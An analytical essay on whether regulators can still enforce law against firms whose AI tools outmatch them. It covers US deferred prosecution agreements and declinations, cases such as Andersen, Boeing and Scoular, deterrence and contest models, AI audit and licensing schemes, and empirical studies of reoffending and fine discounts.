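# Can law still be enforced against firms whose AI outmatches their regulators?

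## How states prosecute, settle with and supervise large firms

To enforce the law against a company, public authorities have to find out that it has broken a rule, prove it, impose a penalty, and check that the company complies afterwards. Even without AI, a large company knows more about its own business than any outsider does and can often outspend the agency that oversees it, so authorities rely heavily on firms to help investigate themselves. If firms benefit more from AI than their regulators do, that reliance could grow until enforcement stops working.

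### Who does what

In the United States, specialised agencies are mainly responsible for detecting breaches. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) polices pollution, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deception and unfair competition. Their inspectors find some breaches, and the agencies learn of others from employees, competitors, journalists and firms that confess. In the European Union, the European Commission investigates competition cases and the largest online platforms, while national authorities handle most other investigations, including those into data protection.

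The standard of proof depends on the kind of case. In the United States, only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, and it must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. An agency suing for a civil penalty generally only has to show that the firm more likely than not broke the law. In the European Union, national prosecutors bring criminal cases, except for fraud against the Union's budget, which a European prosecutor handles. The European Commission's cases are administrative. The Commission itself investigates, decides whether the firm broke the rules and sets the fine, and the firm can then challenge the decision in the Union's courts.

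In principle, American law makes it easy to convict a company. A company is criminally liable for any crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. As Alexander and Arlen note in *Does Conviction Matter?*, this is true even if the employee disobeyed orders and the firm had a good compliance programme. Courts have not settled how the test applies when an AI system does the act and no employee meant it to. Establishing the facts is harder. In *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a 2003 memorandum to all federal prosecutors, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson warned that it is often difficult to tell who in a company did what, since records and staff may be scattered across several countries and the people who knew may have left. The firm's cooperation, he wrote, "may be critical in identifying the culprits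 and locating relevant evidence".

American judges sentence firms in criminal cases, but prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate most outcomes beforehand. In competition cases, the European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also make a firm's promises binding and reopen the case if the firm breaks them. Prosecutors, agencies, courts or outsiders paid by the firm supervise it afterwards. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has little record to judge so far (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

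### The instruments

American prosecutors who think a company has committed a crime can take it to trial, but they nearly always choose one of four other outcomes.

| Outcome | Do prosecutors file a charge? | Does the firm get a conviction? | What does a judge do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Yes | Yes | Accepts or rejects the plea and passes sentence |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Yes, and they drop it later if the firm meets set terms | Not unless it breaks the terms | Approves the delay to the trial |
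| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | Usually not | Not unless it breaks the terms | Usually nothing |
| Declination | No | No | Nothing |

A declination is a decision not to charge a firm, sometimes on condition that it gives up its gains from the misconduct. Declinations have become easier to get. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime, which covers everything except antitrust cases. Under it, a firm that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage will escape prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a firm that narrowly misses those terms will normally get a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) of under three years, no monitor, and a fine at least 50% below the bottom of the usual range.

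A corporate monitor is an outsider, paid by the firm, who checks its compliance after a settlement or conviction and reports to the government or the court. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) notes that the public rarely sees these reports and finds that the benefit of monitoring fades once the monitor leaves. A consent order is a civil settlement with continuing duties, which an agency or court can enforce. It appeals to agencies because, if the firm misbehaves again, they need to prove only a breach of the order and can skip the original argument about the law.

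Besides fining a firm, a state can take away its business by banning it from a market, for instance by cancelling a licence or barring the firm from government contracts. Convictions often trigger bans, but Alexander and Arlen point out that agencies can usually exempt a convicted firm, and can also ban a firm that got a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can take the guilty plea from a subsidiary that a ban would not hurt.

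### One firm's path through a DPA

Suppose a listed company called Halden makes pollution sensors for power stations, and for four years its engineers have faked the test results they send to the EPA. One of them tells the agency. The EPA can tell that the sensors read low but not who knew, so it passes the case to the Justice Department, and prosecutors demand documents. Halden hires a law firm, which interviews the staff, reads their email and gives prosecutors an account of what happened.

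Prosecutors now weigh the nine factors in the department's guidelines. These include the seriousness of the offence, how far up the company it went, the firm's record, its cooperation, and the harm a conviction would do to innocent employees and shareholders. Two senior managers at Halden knew about the offence, which counts against the firm, but it has sacked them both and has no previous offences. After some months of bargaining, the two sides agree on a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

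Halden signs a statement of facts admitting what its people did. Prosecutors file the agreement in federal court together with the criminal charge. A trial would normally have to start within 70 days, so a judge approves a pause. The judge does little else. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned 12 judges who had handled such cases, and they said they were generally not involved in the process (*Corporate Crime*, 2009).

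Over the next three years Halden pays a penalty, surrenders its profits from the fraud, rebuilds its testing department and pays for a monitor. If it breaks the terms, prosecutors can revive the charge and use Halden's own admissions against it, which makes a conviction very likely. If it keeps them, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge, leaving Halden without a criminal record.

A real agreement from July 2026 is similar. Prosecutors charged Scoular, an agricultural supply company in Nebraska, over more than $400,000 in bribes to Mexican officials, paid through customs brokers so that its rail shipments would avoid inspection fees and delays, as Paul, Weiss reported. Scoular got a three-year DPA, with a penalty of about $9.8 million and a forfeiture of $414,351, according to A&O Shearman's *FCPA settlement tied to cartel bribes at U.S./Mexico border*. The scheme ran from 2013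 to 2019, so if all goes to plan, the case will close in 2029, ten years after the conduct stopped.

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with defrauding the government, in a case that grew out of two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and gave it a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors found in 2024 that Boeing had violated the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked the court to drop the charge. The new agreement was milder in form than the DPA, though it came with $1.1 billion to pay. O'Connor thought it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", Insurance Journal (2026) reported, but concluded that he had no authority to refuse. The victims' families appealed and lost in the Fifth Circuit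 (2026).

### Why prosecutors turned to agreements

From 1993 to 2003 the Justice Department never signed more than four deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in a year, by GAO's count. It signed 17 in fiscal year 2005 and 38 in 2007. The usual explanation for the increase is the collapse of Arthur Andersen after its indictment.

Andersen, once the largest accounting firm in the United States, audited Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in December 2001. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the firm for obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The SEC's chairman said the same day that any effects were "expected to be temporary" (*Pitt Statement on Andersen Indictment*, 2002), but by the time a jury convicted Andersen in June, the Southeast Missourian was already calling the firm "crippled". The basic maximum fine was $500,000, which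 was small for a company of that size, although the court could go up to twice any gain or damage. But Andersen could not survive an SEC rule that barred any firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies, and thousands of people lost their jobs. The firm told the SEC (2002) that it would stop practising before the Commission by the end of August, and the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy revoked its licence on August 16.

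In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the accounting firm's 2002 conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then the verdict had "effectively destroyed the firm", according to Accounting Today's *Andersen Conviction Reversed*.

Thompson issued his memorandum in January 2003, between Andersen's conviction and its reversal. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) describes it as the document that officially endorsed DPAs. A short passage lets prosecutors offer a company "immunity or amnesty or pretrial diversion" when they need its cooperation and cannot get it otherwise. Thompson's stated aim was to get tougher on companies that only pretend to cooperate. The memorandum does not mention Andersen, and three months earlier he had publicly welcomed the firm's maximum sentence, in *Statement by Deputy Attorney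 General Larry D. Thompson* (2002). The text therefore gives little support for reading it as a promise never to destroy another firm by prosecuting it. Thompson listed harm to innocent third parties among the nine factors, but added that nearly every conviction causes some and that this alone is no reason to hold back.

There seem to have been two motives. One was the fear of wrecking a company, as had happened with Andersen, which GAO found people still citing as the prime example in 2009. The other was the trade set out in the memorandum, leniency in return for information. In 2008 Filip, a later Deputy Attorney General, wrote revised principles into the prosecutors' manual and made them binding on every federal prosecutor (*Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, 2008).

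The fear that conviction destroys a company may have been exaggerated. Shirley cites work by Markoff, who followed publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found that conviction had put none of them out of business. Andersen differed from these companies because it was a partnership and depended on a licence that a felony conviction took away. It had also received leniency before, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Crime Without Conviction*, which lists a 1996 deferred prosecution agreement with the firm.

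Agreements replaced convictions mainly for large companies. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the regional U.S. Attorneys' Offices brought 1,659 corporate prosecutions and signed 94 agreements, while the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which more often handles large multinationals, brought 38 prosecutions and signed 44 agreements. The balance has since shifted somewhat back toward convictions. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts 248 guilty pleas among 331 corporate resolutions from 2022 to 2025, and every resolution worth $1 billion or more was a guilty plea. It is disputed whether deferred prosecution agreements deter as well as guilty pleas do.

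Both motives also apply to firms with powerful AI, and are probably stronger there. A company whose models run inside hospitals, banks and ministries can argue that prosecuting it would harm many innocent third parties. Prosecutors who cannot understand a system without its maker's help will concede more to get that help.

### Three capacity gaps

A capacity gap is the difference between what a firm and its regulator can do, and it comes in legal, technical and lobbying forms.

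Large firms have long had an advantage over the government in investigating, arguing and litigating. Wiggin and Dana's *DOJ Releases New Guidelines on Prosecution of Business Organizations* (2003) quotes a federal prosecutor who was happy to let defence lawyers do the work of an investigation, since they "often have greater resources than the government".

The technical gap is regulators' limited understanding of what they regulate. Under the Basel II banking rules, large banks disclosed their internal risk models to supervisors who mostly could not tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became clear only in the 2008 crisis. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) uses the case to distinguish formal compliance from the capacity to govern, since the banks had filed everything required of them. For AI, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding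 of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which it attributes partly to uncompetitive pay.

The lobbying gap concerns influence over what the rules are and how strictly they are enforced, and a firm that gains this influence may never need to break a law. The technical gap widens the lobbying gap, because a regulator without enough expertise has to rely on advice from industry, which also reflects industry's interests.

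By late 2026 AI agents could work for long stretches alone or in large teams, and could finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A firm can use them to read and draft documents in bulk and to search a statute for the reading that suits it best. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) quotes a scholar who reports that AI systems have already modelled tax avoidance, and who worries that enforcement is split among many small, poorly funded bodies. A firm can also change its software faster than an inspector can study it, and can tailor a separate argument to every official it lobbies at almost no cost. Regulators can use the same tools if they have the budget and the permission.

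That last point is why it matters whether a firm sells AI or merely uses it. A bank or a drug company buys its AI from a developer, and its regulator can buy from the same developer, so money and better procurement could close much of the gap. But a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can keep its best system for itself. It also knows more than anyone else about the product being regulated, and its regulator may have to rent investigative tools from it.

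Enforcement can also fail because a government chooses not to enforce the law, which from outside can look much like being unable to. Boeing's charge went away because the government decided to drop it, not because of clever lawyering. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a tally by the campaign group Public Citizen in which the second Trump administration has cancelled or frozen enforcement against more than 170 companies. But the record is mixed. In 2025 the Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed no monitors, but it also indicted three companies, its first such indictments in 15 years, as Tonolli, a lawyer at the firm Cahill, observed.

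### When enforcement holds

Enforcement against a firm works if the authorities find its breaches, the sanctions exceed what the firm gained from them, and the firm makes lasting changes to its conduct. Andersen's case met the first condition and surely the second, but the firm did not survive to be reformed. Boeing paid, but prosecutors found that it had not changed enough under its first agreement.

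Even in a straightforward case, it can be hard to judge whether a penalty was large enough. Scoular's penalty was more than twenty times the bribes, but the bribes were the cost of the scheme. The company gained by avoiding fees and delays over six years, and an outsider would have to start from the company's own books to estimate that gain.

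## What models of deterrence predict when a firm gains the advantage

Whether a penalty is large enough depends on the odds of having to pay it as well as on its size. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, gave economists their standard way of combining the two. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on anything else. For a firm that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result of a gamble, this reduces to a short condition. The law deters the firm if

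p × F > G

where p is the chance that the state sanctions the firm, F is the size of the sanction, and G is what the firm gains from the offence. A one-in-ten chance of a €100 million fine weighs the same as a certain fine of €10 million.

Becker concluded that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because police and judges cost money while a fine costs society almost nothing. But legislatures often cap the fines that companies can face, and once the fine, F, has reached its cap, deterrence depends on p, the probability of being caught.

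Becker's model accounts for technology only on the state's side, where fingerprinting, wiretaps and computers make it cheaper to convict people. His formula for producing convictions has no term for what the accused spends on avoiding conviction, which is a serious omission when the accused is a large company with good lawyers.

### A contest over the odds

A simple way to put a capacity gap into Becker's condition is to treat each case as a contest, in which both sides spend money and the one that gets more done is likelier to win:

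p = a_r·x_r / (a_r·x_r + a_f·x_f)

Here x_r and x_f are what the regulator and the firm spend, and a_r and a_f are how much useful work each gets out of a euro. Economists often use this form for lawsuits and lobbying fights. The regulator's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of its useful work to the firm's, so if the firm gets three times as much done, the regulator wins one time in four.

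Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion is considering a breach that would earn it €200 million. The law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models, so the company can be fined at most €1.2 billion. This example assumes that the regulator always notices a breach, that a losing firm always pays the maximum, and that both sides' budgets are fixed, with the firm outspending the regulator 3 to 1. It also assumes that the firm would pay its lawyers anyway, so their cost does not reduce its gain from the breach.

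| Situation | Firm's advantage | Regulator's chance of winning | Expected fine | Does the fine deter the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 3 to 1 | 25% | €300 million | Yes |
| AI triples the firm's productivity | 9 to 1 | 10% | €120 million | No |
| AI triples both sides' productivity | 3 to 1 | 25% | €300 million | Yes |
| AI triples the firm's productivity and the regulator doubles its spending | 4.5 to 1 | 18% | €218 million | Yes |

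The firm breaks even at an advantage of 5 to 1, where the regulator wins one case in six and the expected fine is exactly €200 million. A firm that starts at 3 to 1 would reach that point with a productivity gain of two-thirds that the regulator cannot match, so its productivity would not have to triple. AI that helps both sides equally does not change the odds.

If the breach would earn the firm €1.5 billion, which is more than the largest possible fine, the firm comes out ahead even if the regulator wins every case. Better AI for the regulator would not help, and the maximum fine was too small to deter the firm even before it had AI.

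Budgets would not really stay fixed. A firm that faces a larger fine has reason to spend more on fighting it. Suppose the regulator's budget is fixed and the firm picks whatever spending minimises its expected fine and its legal bill together. The expected fine then works out as the square root of F × a_r·x_r / a_f. Quadrupling the maximum fine only doubles the expected fine, because the firm buys itself better odds. (The bigger legal bill is a deterrent too, which softens the point a little.)

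How effort affects the odds of winning is also a guess. Extra work counts for less in some cases, such as those decided by a damning email that no amount of lawyering can explain away. If the odds depend on the square root of each side's effort, the regulator still wins one case in four when the firm has a 9 to 1 advantage, and the fine still deters the €200 million breach. If they depend on the square of the effort, the regulator wins only one case in ten at the original 3 to 1, and deterrence fails before anyone has bought any AI. The theory doesn't establish which version is closer to real litigation.

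### Other sanctions

A state can do more than impose fines, and assuming that it notices every breach is optimistic. The next table keeps the €200 million gain and changes one thing at a time. The case with a ten-year delay assumes that the firm discounts future money at 8% a year and pays no interest on the fine.

| What the firm faces | Expected loss if the regulator wins 1 case in 4 | Expected loss if it wins 1 in 10 |
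|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €300 million | €120 million |
| Maximum fine, and it must repay the gain | €350 million | €140 million |
| Maximum fine, but the regulator notices only a third of breaches | €100 million | €40 million |
| Maximum fine, paid ten years later | €139 million | €56 million |
| Maximum fine, and a ban that costs it €5 billion | €1,550 million | €620 million |

Making firms repay their gains raises the break-even advantage only from 5:1 to 6:1, because a firm that wins its case repays nothing. It has a larger effect on the €1.5 billion breach, which the law can now deter, but only if the regulator wins more than about 56% of the time.

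When detection is uncertain, p becomes the chance of noticing the breach multiplied by the chance of winning the case. At the original odds of winning, the regulator has to notice more than two in three breaches to deter the €200 million one. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, even noticing every breach is not enough. AI could make detection harder or easier, since a firm can use it to hide a breach and an agency can use it to search the firm's filings for one.

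A firm that is more likely to win in court also has less reason to confess, so the authorities find out less. Suppose the firm has already committed the breach and can avoid a fine by confessing and handing over the €200 million, which is roughly what American prosecutors offer in some declinations. If it expects to lose one case in four, fighting costs it €350 million on average, so it should confess. If it expects to lose one in ten, fighting costs €140 million on average, so it should say nothing. Since authorities depend on such confessions, losing them could be the worse of the two losses.

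Delay helps the firm nearly as much as the AI did. Ten years of appeals cut the present value of the expected fine from €300 million to €139 million, even if the odds of being fined stay the same.

A fine on the firm may not deter a manager who will earn a €1 million bonus from the breach, because the shareholders bear the loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether punishing employees makes economic sense when the firm is already liable. The argument for it is strongest where the firm's own fine is too small. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) considered prison a possible second-best when a legal limit, or the offender's lack of money, makes a fine too weak. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the penalty must be as bad for the manager as losing €10 million. Few managers could pay such a fine, but a prison sentence might be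 severe enough, and the firm cannot serve it for them. The capacity gap remains, though, because prosecutors still have to show who made the decision, and the firm may well pay for the manager's defence, with the same lawyers and the same AI.

A ban on the product is the strongest deterrent because the cap does not limit it. It deters the €200 million breach even at odds of one in ten, and at the original odds it just about deters the €1.5 billion one. However, the firm has to believe that the state would impose it. If hospitals and ministries depend on the product, the firm might put the chance of a ban at one in ten even after losing the case. The expected loss from a ban then falls from €5 billion to €500 million, and at the worse odds the €200 million breach pays again. Hamdani and Klement, who had the collapse of Arthur Andersen in mind, also argued that very harsh penalties on a professional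 firm might discourage people inside it from monitoring for misconduct.

### Courts or regulators

If bigger penalties provoke bigger defences, small penalties that firms do not bother to fight might be better. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) used this idea in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. They use "subversion" to mean anything a firm does to escape a penalty by putting pressure on the person enforcing it. That covers bribes and threats, but also delay, complaints to superiors and donations to political opponents.

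To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a safety measure costs a firm €10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The state has three ways to make the firm buy it.

- Under strict liability, the firm pays after any accident, whatever precautions it took. The measure lowers its chance of paying by four percentage points, so the penalty has to be at least €250 million.
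- Under negligence, the firm pays only if there is an accident and it skipped the measure. The penalty has to be at least €200 million.
- Under regulation, an inspector checks whether the measure is in place. If the inspector catches half of the firms that skip it, a fine of €20 million is enough.

Now suppose the firm can escape any penalty by spending €100 million on lawyers, delay and political pressure. It will do that rather than pay a €200 million penalty for negligence. With a 5% chance of facing that penalty each year, its expected cost is €5 million a year, which is less than the cost of the safety measure, so it skips the measure. Strict liability fails in the same way. But the firm won't spend €100 million to escape a €20 million fine, so the regulation still works. The fine can be this small because skipped precautions are much more common than accidents, so inspectors can impose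 it more often.

Glaeser and Shleifer describe a better technology for subverting justice as a fall in the cost of escape, which seems a fair description of what AI for litigation and lobbying would do. In the example, if the cost falls from €100 million to €15 million, regulation fails as well. They then advise having no rule at all, since the firm will escape it and the money spent on escaping is wasted. Their model therefore predicts that as firms get better at resisting enforcement, strict liability will fail first, then negligence, and finally regulation with modest fines. It also counts against Becker's cheap policy of rare and enormous fines, because firms have the most to gain from escaping those.

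Size has the same effect as technology in this model. The harm a firm does and the penalty needed to prevent it grow with the firm, but the cost of wearing down a judge does not. Glaeser and Shleifer think this happened in the late nineteenth century. They cite Fishback and Kantor's estimate that the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% got nothing. They also compare Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Poland created a strict securities regulator and its stock market grew, while the Czech Republic relied mostly on the courts and its market collapsed amid fraud.

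I would not put too much weight on those cases, because two countries can differ in many ways and the American reforms came years or decades later than the model implies they should have.

Their Russian example is closer to an outmatched regulator's situation. An anti-monopoly commission set up in 1992 could not stand up to the large enterprises, so it listed small firms such as bakeries instead, and some of these firms paid bribes to be removed from the lists.

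The argument for regulation also assumes that inspectors can check whether a firm has taken the required precautions. An inspector can see whether a guard rail is in place, but experts do not agree on which measures make a frontier AI model safe. A vague duty to manage risks would lead to the long arguments that small fines were supposed to avoid, and a firm with good AI could search a more precise rule for loopholes. Glaeser and Shleifer also accept that industries can capture regulators.

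Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the same two systems but left out subversion. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four things that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability leaves decisions to the firm, which usually knows more about the risk but may never pay in full for the harm. In his formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a firm that could cause €10 billion of harm, but has €4 billion in assets and a one-in-two chance of being sued, takes only as much care as if the harm were €2 billion. The regulator in the model cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for some firms and too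 lax for the most dangerous.

Shavell concluded that it is generally best to combine liability with regulation, and to set a lower regulatory standard than regulation alone would need, unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing. A capacity gap favours regulation if the firm can defeat lawsuits and so has less to fear from liability, but it favours liability if the regulator does not understand the firm's technology and so sets a badly fitting standard. His model also assumes that firms obey the standard, which is in doubt when their AI outmatches the regulator.

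Shavell and Glaeser and Shleifer disagree about rich defendants. On Shavell's reasoning, a wealthy firm is a good candidate for liability because it can pay. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that as American firms grew richer during the nineteenth century, the country moved towards regulation because firms could use their wealth to avoid paying. Both points could apply to a frontier AI developer, which might be rich enough to fight any ordinary claim but unable to pay for a catastrophe.

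### Who has to produce the evidence

In all these models the state has to detect the firm's wrongdoing. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, consider a firm that also controls much of the evidence. In their model an AI vendor decides how open to audits its system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. Its customer can monitor the system, but gains less from doing so if switching to another vendor is expensive. The vendor provides only the minimum openness that buyers require, since any more would just help people find its faults.

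In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, a system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing to fix it. The vendor reduces this to 37% when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits, to 27% when customers can switch more easily, and to zero when strong independent audits are added as well. Independent audits alone could also bring it to zero if they were strong enough, because the vendor cannot weaken them by keeping its system closed. The figures are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit done for show adds little.

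A more radical answer is to make the firm prove that it complies. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, designed a scheme in which an AI provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence's value depends on the evidence the regulator sees of how the provider's system performs. The regulator sets the terms so that only compliant providers can expect to earn back the fee, which means it does not have to work out which providers are cheating. Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence pays 250 to any system that passes a test. If non-compliant systems pass at most 6% of the time, they earn at most 15 on average, so their providers have no reason to enter.

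As their main result, Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can keep out every provider who breaks the rules, and no one else, only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. The set of forbidden results must also include its own boundary. Many sensible rules fail this test. One example is a rule that a system must be more than 70% accurate for both men and women. If one model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores the reverse, both break the rule. But a provider who sends each query to one of them at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

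Checklists are generally vulnerable to mixing, because a system that fails any one item is non-compliant, but a mixture of such systems can average the failures away. The regulator can forbid all the mixtures too, but that shuts out some honest providers. It can instead regulate an average across groups, which is a different and perhaps weaker rule.

When a firm outmatches its regulator, shifting the burden of proof matters because it changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. In the contest model, a firm wins by creating doubt. Under a licensing scheme, doubt keeps the firm from getting a licence, so it has to use its superior knowledge of its own system to resolve the regulator's doubts. But the scheme assumes that providers are rational and that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. It also relies on incentives and does not physically stop anyone from deploying a model.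 Someone still has to act against a provider that skips the licence, with the same odds of success as in an ordinary enforcement case.

### What the models take for granted

None of these models measures how much AI helps either side. The tripling in the worked example is an assumption, and experiments on legal work can only partly replace it, because a lawyer who finishes a brief faster will not necessarily win the case.

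The models also treat a firm as one person who calculates. Real managers may overestimate the odds of getting caught, or care more about a scandal than about the fine. Becker noted that offenders seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which a risk-neutral firm would not do. But the estimates he relied on covered seven ordinary felonies, such as robbery and burglary, so they provide little evidence about how company boards behave.

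The p × F model also does not account for loopholes. A firm that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording has committed no breach, so p is zero and the size of the fine does not matter. The contest model applies only when the regulator is trying to win, so it does not cover a case like Boeing's, which the government chose to drop.

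## Statistical studies of prosecution agreements and guilty pleas

The Justice Department has long said that an agreement can change a company as much as a conviction can. In 2012 Lanny Breuer, then an assistant attorney general, said that in many ways deferred prosecution agreements had "the same punitive, deterrent, and rehabilitative effect as a guilty plea". If he was right, companies that got agreements should break the law no more often afterwards than companies that pleaded guilty. Researchers can check this, at least for detected offences.

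### Reoffending after a settlement

Shirley collected 212 settlements that American public companies made with federal prosecutors between 2001 and 2018. Of these, 127 were prosecution agreements and 85 were guilty pleas. Shirley treats non-prosecution agreements as a kind of deferred prosecution agreement.

Shirley's study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much one group changes with how much another changes over the same years. Suppose that 20% of a group of firms offend in a typical year before they sign deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), and 10% do afterwards. Meanwhile, the rate among firms that have not settled falls from 20% to 18%. The method attributes two points of the first group's ten-point drop to a general trend and the other eight to the DPAs. Shirley's regressions cover 2003 to 2018, use only each firm's first settlement, and allow for permanent differences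 between firms.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that a firm offends in a given year. The last column gives the probability of finding a gap at least this wide between DPAs and guilty pleas if both had the same effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| Type of misconduct | Change after a DPA | Change after a guilty plea | Probability of such a gap by chance |
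|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that the Justice Department prosecuted | −14 | +2 | 0.04 |
| Accounting misconduct that the SEC punished | −8 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Violations of federal, state and local regulations | +7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Serious corrections to published accounts | +3 | +6 | 0.31 |

Repeat crime is the only outcome that clearly differs between the two groups, and it is lower among DPA firms. The paper's abstract also reports that DPA firms go on to violate more regulations than firms that plead guilty, but the paper's own test does not establish that difference, and the rise among DPA firms is of borderline statistical significance. Among firms that had committed financial crimes, such as bribery and fraud, violations rose by 9 points after a DPA and by 15 after a guilty plea, so if either group did worse, it was the firms that pleaded guilty.

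The result on repeat crime does not hold for financial crimes either. Prosecuted crime fell by 18 points after DPAs and by 21 after guilty pleas, but the second figure is very rough because only 18 of the 111 financial cases in the sample ended in a plea. DPAs kept a clear advantage on accounting, with SEC actions falling by 10 points after DPAs and rising by 8 after pleas.

It is not clear how DPAs reduce crime, if they do. They might work by forcing firms to rebuild their compliance departments, which guilty pleas generally do not do. But Shirley found no significant difference in effectiveness between agreements that required a compliance programme, a compliance overseer or a monitor and agreements that did not.

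It is also unclear whether deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) themselves reduce reoffending, because prosecutors choose which firms get one. In this sample, 38 of 43 foreign-bribery cases ended in an agreement, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in a guilty plea, so comparing DPAs with pleas largely means comparing bribery with pollution. The study's design can control for permanent differences between firms, but not for changes that prosecutors anticipated. A company that has already sacked the managers responsible is more likely to get a DPA and probably less likely to offend again, whether it signs a DPA or pleads guilty.

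Timing also makes the results harder to interpret. Every firm in the sample had committed a crime before it settled, and the measure of crime appears to include that first offence, so some improvement afterwards is almost guaranteed. That improvement would be larger for bribery schemes that run for years, as Scoular's did, and these mostly end in DPAs. New crimes also take time to surface. Shirley estimates a gap of two to four years between the end of misconduct and its punishment, but the data stop in 2018, two years after the last settlements in the regressions.

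### What an agreement costs the firm

*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) found that firms that signed DPAs or NPAs later did worse than firms that the government prosecuted, contradicting supporters' argument that DPAs spare employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. The study compared 109 firms with agreements to 496 prosecuted firms. Stock returns for the firms with agreements were 15.5 percentage points lower after one year and 21.4 points lower after three. Their sales and staff numbers also fell behind over the three years, by about 11 points each.

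If the agreements caused these losses, they fail to protect innocent people, but they are also a harsher punishment than their critics think. Compliance costs might be part of the reason. Walmart paid $137 million to settle a bribery case in 2019, and Shirley cites the company's estimate that the related investigations and compliance work had cost more than $900 million.

However, the paper was marked as preliminary, and it has the same selection problem. Prosecutors weigh the harm to innocent people, so a fragile company is more likely to get an agreement. Fragile companies would probably have done worse than the others anyway.

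Selection also weakens Markoff's finding that conviction did not put public companies out of business. Prosecutors who feared that a conviction would destroy a company could offer it an agreement instead, so the convicted companies would be mostly those likely to survive. The finding is good evidence that a large firm can usually survive a conviction, but much weaker evidence about a firm that would lose its licence or government contracts if convicted, as some frontier AI developers might.

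### Discounts on fines

The US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise judges but do not bind them, set out how to calculate a company's fine. They start with a base fine, often the firm's gain from the crime. The company then gets a culpability score, which rises for things like a criminal record or the involvement of senior managers and falls for cooperation. The score determines two multipliers, and multiplying the base fine by each gives the bottom and top of the recommended range.

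*DPA Discounts*, by Haugh and McCartney, uses the example of VimpelCom, a telecoms company that bribed officials in Uzbekistan. Its base fine was its gain of $523 million. Its score started at five, rose by five for its size and the role of its senior staff, and fell by two for cooperating. A score of eight means multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, so the fine range ran from $837 million to $1.67 billion. In its 2016 DPA, VimpelCom agreed to pay $460 million, which was 45% below the bottom of the range and less than its gain. By Becker's condition, that fine alone would not have deterred the crime even if VimpelCom had been certain of getting caught.

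Haugh and McCartney analysed 55 DPAs and NPAs in foreign-bribery cases since 2011. In 44 of them the penalty was below the bottom of the range, and in none was it above the top. The median discount was 25%. In 16 of the 44 agreements that stated a base fine, the firm paid less than that base, and so possibly less than it had gained. This does not prove that the crimes were profitable, because firms often owe money to other agencies as well. In Shirley's sample, regulators brought a parallel action against 64% of the firms with agreements.

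Haugh and McCartney also concluded that culpability has no significant effect on what a firm pays. This is less convincing than their finding about discounts, because their regression adds the culpability score to the base fine, whereas the guidelines multiply the two. In a sample with penalties of very different sizes, differences in the base fine will hide the effects of the other variables. Also, with a uniform 25% discount from the bottom of the range, a more culpable firm still pays more because its range starts higher.

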